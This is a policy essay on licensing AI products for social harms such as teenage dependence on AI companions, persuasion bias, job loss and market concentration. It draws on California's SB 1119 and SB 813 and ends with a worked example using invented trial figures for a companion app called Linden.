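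Dependence qualifies for an entry test under the sorting rule, but a general law, such as the two-hour limit, deals with much of it more easily. An entry test is worthwhile only for questions that general law leaves open, such as whether a particular AI companion still makes teenagers worse off after it has adopted every required feature.

The July version of Adam's Law would probably not cover a small average harm spread over millions of children. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), that version covered only harm "proximately caused" by the chatbot, and psychological harm had to be both severe and reasonably foreseeable. An earlier version, quoted in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), said severe *or* reasonably foreseeable. In that letter, business groups called defining harm one of the bill's most difficult tasks.

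### Persuasion

A company can measure how persuasive its model is before release, so an entry test can include that measurement, but nobody can forecast the model's effect on a country's opinions this way. An assistant's consistent bias towards one party is easier to regulate, because outsiders can demonstrate it and the company can correct it. The sorting rule therefore suggests a licence condition with a penalty for such bias.

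In the United States a court would probably strike that penalty down as a punishment for speech. In other countries judges might allow it, but the officials who ran the test could favour their own government. So an effect can meet all three conditions even though no government should have the power to punish it. It would be safer to require the company to give universities and journalists enough access to run the tests, and to let them publish the results.

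### Job loss

The World Internet Conference report cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Of those jobs, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI, where employment among people in their fifties rose. Like the American payroll studies, the research could not isolate the effect of AI. No official could divide the 268,000 jobs among the companies whose models Korean employers use, so the loss is a matter for benefits, training and taxation.

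Imposing licence conditions only for harms that officials can trace to one company can treat a small harm more strictly than a large one. Suppose one company's software eliminated 2,000 jobs at a single port. Officials could trace the loss and perhaps make the company pay for retraining as a condition of its licence. Four rivals whose similar products together eliminated 200,000 office jobs would face no condition. The difference is defensible if general law already helps the office workers, but otherwise leaving the problem to general law does nothing for them.

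A licence can still require things a developer controls, such as data on how customers use its models, but it cannot require a stable number of trainees.

### Concentration of power

In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, found that a small number of companies supplied the specialised chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI. The World Internet Conference report points out that a failure at one of them could disrupt several financial institutions at once.

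Market shares are easy to measure and to attribute to a developer, but a developer can't easily make itself smaller. It can let customers move their data to a rival, avoid exclusive contracts, and prepare a plan for keeping essential services running if it fails, so these would make good licence conditions. Its size is better left to competition authorities, which can block a merger or seek to break up a company.

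An entry test would examine newcomers, who have no power yet, so the conditions should apply once a developer has grown. They could begin when it reaches a set market share, or when a set number of banks and hospitals depend on it. Sales may be the wrong measure, because a small company whose assistant drafted most of a parliament's briefing papers would have considerable power and very little revenue.

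### A social impact statement

An applicant should file a social impact statement if its product could have a social effect that the licence should cover. The statement would describe the expected users and how they live now, forecast how the product would change their lives, with a range of uncertainty, list the features the company could alter, and name the result that would trigger a review.

The risk assessment in the July version of Adam's Law is a useful start. It had to cover the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, evidence from actual use, and academic research, but not a baseline or comparison group. Without them, a company could truthfully report that 6% of its users were severely lonely, and nobody could tell whether that was good or bad.

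A mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, which the World Internet Conference report also cites, shows why the comparison matters. Students who practised with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better while they had it, but in examinations without it they scored about 17% lower than students who had never used AI. A statement that reported only the practice scores would have presented the tutor as a success.

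For a product that millions of people already use, the authority could require a staggered release, in which a random tenth of accounts get a new version first and are compared with the rest. This would measure how the new version's effects differ from the old one's, but not the effect of having the product at all.

Officials also need a way to deal with empty statements. An authority could adapt the scale Reuel and colleagues used to rate detail, adding categories for subjects such as dependence and hiring. It could then send back incomplete statements before considering whether the effects were acceptable. A bad study could still score well if it were reported thoroughly, so someone independent has to check the analysis.

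The July version of Adam's Law required the state's attorney general to create a process for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data. The official digest of the enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), mentions no such process. The attorney general may obtain a full audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. This access may be enough to check whether a company has parental controls, but researchers looking for a small change across millions of users would need the underlying data. They could analyse it on a secure system without copying anyone's conversations.

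### Proof, reasons and appeal

A law could split the burden of proof, so that unclear evidence does not automatically defeat one side. The applicant would have to supply an adequate study or risk refusal. To refuse because of harm, the authority would then have to prove that the harm exceeded a threshold. The law should also state how certain the authority must be, since "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing" can lead to opposite decisions on the same data.

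The authority would publish its reasons, including its estimate of the harm and the uncertainty range. The applicant could reply before the decision and appeal to a court or independent tribunal, with a deadline for each step. Even voluntary standards can cause disputes over procedure. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the draft bill did not make clear what evidence would support the standards or how courts would review them. That complaint would be much more serious against an authority that could keep a product off the market.

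### Who should decide

An expert agency is best at judging whether a trial is sound, but it has no special knowledge of how much teenage loneliness a country should accept in return for a popular product. The July draft of SB 813 partly addressed this through the membership of its commission, which included representatives of large and small AI businesses, workers and civil society, as well as an academic, an accountant and the attorney general. The chamber of commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. That is a strong objection to having them write technical standards, but a weaker one to letting them set a limit on social harm, which is partly a question of values. The enacted law instead put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*,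 from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

A minister can weigh different kinds of considerations against each other and answers to voters for the result, but may also want the company's investment or favour. The events of June 2026 count against leaving such a decision to the executive.

Legislatures can refuse a whole class of product without singling out a company. California did this with SB 867, a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The time limit is sensible when evidence is thin, because legislators must reconsider the ban or let it lapse. But legislatures are slow. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025 and signed Adam's Law almost a year later, by which time the companies had replaced many of the models. A public vote might be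 no quicker or fairer. In 2026 OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after critics said the ordinary legislative process was better. Adam's Law built on their proposal, according to the committee's analysis.

A citizens' panel of perhaps 100 people, chosen by lot, could hear evidence over several weekends. Its members would not face election, and most would have no stake in the industry. But they would be accountable to nobody, and whoever chose the witnesses could influence the outcome.

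These bodies can share the work. A citizens' panel would advise the legislature on the threshold, and the legislature would then name the effects and the standard of proof. The agency would apply the threshold to each company. A minister could ask the agency to reconsider a case but could not decide it. This would be slower than letting one official decide, though most of the delay would come before any company applied.

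### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Linden, an AI companion with 20 million teenage users, has applied to renew the licence it needs to serve people under 18. By law, the authority must refuse if the service raises the share of teenagers with severe dependence on AI companions by more than half a percentage point, which for Linden would be 100,000 people.

An independent team recruits 8,000 teenagers who have never used Linden and gives a randomly chosen half access for six months. The other half may use any companion except Linden. At the end, 6% of the Linden group are severely dependent, compared with 5% of the other group. The estimated rise is one percentage point, or 200,000 teenagers if the result holds for all of Linden's users.

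With 4,000 people in each group, the 95% range around that estimate runs from roughly zero to two points, so Linden may have harmed anywhere from zero to 400,000 teenagers on balance. The authority refuses if the whole range lies above the threshold, approves if the whole range lies below it, and imposes conditions if the range includes it.

| Size of each group | Severely dependent without and with Linden | Estimated rise, in points | 95% range, in points | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
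|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5% and 6% | 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 | Conditions |
| 20,000 | 5% and 6% | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Refusal |
| 20,000 | 5% and 5% | 0.0 | -0.4 to 0.4 | Approval |

The authority would attach conditions to the licence after the small trial and refuse it after the large one, even though the estimated harm is the same. The conditions might include a two-hour daily limit that parents cannot raise and a trial of 40,000 teenagers within a year. If most of the harm fell on 13- and 14-year-olds, the authority could raise the minimum age instead of refusing the licence.

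The standard of proof matters as much as the size of the trial. Based on the small trial alone, officials would estimate about a five-in-six chance that the true rise exceeded half a point. Under a "more likely than not" standard, they would refuse Linden straight away. The range rule requires much stronger proof for a refusal, which is reasonable when millions of users may value the service, but it lets possible harm continue for another year.

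It also gives Linden a reason to run a poor trial. With only 400 people in each group, the range would run from about minus two points to four, and the authority would impose conditions almost regardless of the true effect. The law should therefore set a minimum trial size and treat any application that falls short as incomplete.

A trial cannot determine what the threshold should be. If the legislature had set it at 2.5 points, the small trial would have been enough for approval, with an estimated 200,000 additional dependent teenagers.

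The comparison group may use other companions so that the trial measures roughly what would change if Linden closed and its users went elsewhere. But if every companion were equally harmful, the trials would show no difference, and Linden and its rivals would all pass even though teenagers as a whole were worse off. The sorting rule leaves that problem to general law.

Lawsuits would not fill the gap, because even if Linden helped nobody, it caused only one in six of the 1.2 million cases of severe dependence among its teenage users.

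### Grading without refusing

A voluntary certificate can use the same evidence without excluding anyone. The July draft of SB 813 had two levels, a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The enacted law dropped both, but two levels would work well for certifying social performance.

An assessor could give Linden a middle grade because its range includes the threshold, and publish its figures beside those of its rivals. Linden would stay on sale, so the assessor would need less proof than a refusal would require. Grades could also cover effects that the sorting rule keeps out of licensing decisions. Bookkeeping software might earn a better grade for features that help trainees learn the work, even if nobody could show how the software had affected hiring.

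The worst companies may not apply, and a teenager choosing a companion is unlikely to look up the product's grade. Certificates therefore depend on parents, app stores, schools and others to act on them. If a state bought companions or tutors only from companies with a top grade, the certificate would become an entry criterion for that market, and a company that missed the grade should receive reasons and a chance to appeal.

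Companies also need a reason to apply. The July draft would have given careful developers one by making an audit that followed the state's standards relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. TechNet, an industry group, warned that California, Ohio and Connecticut could end up with conflicting ideas of best practice. Such conflicts matter less for social grades than for binding rules, because a company graded differently in two states can still sell the same product in both.
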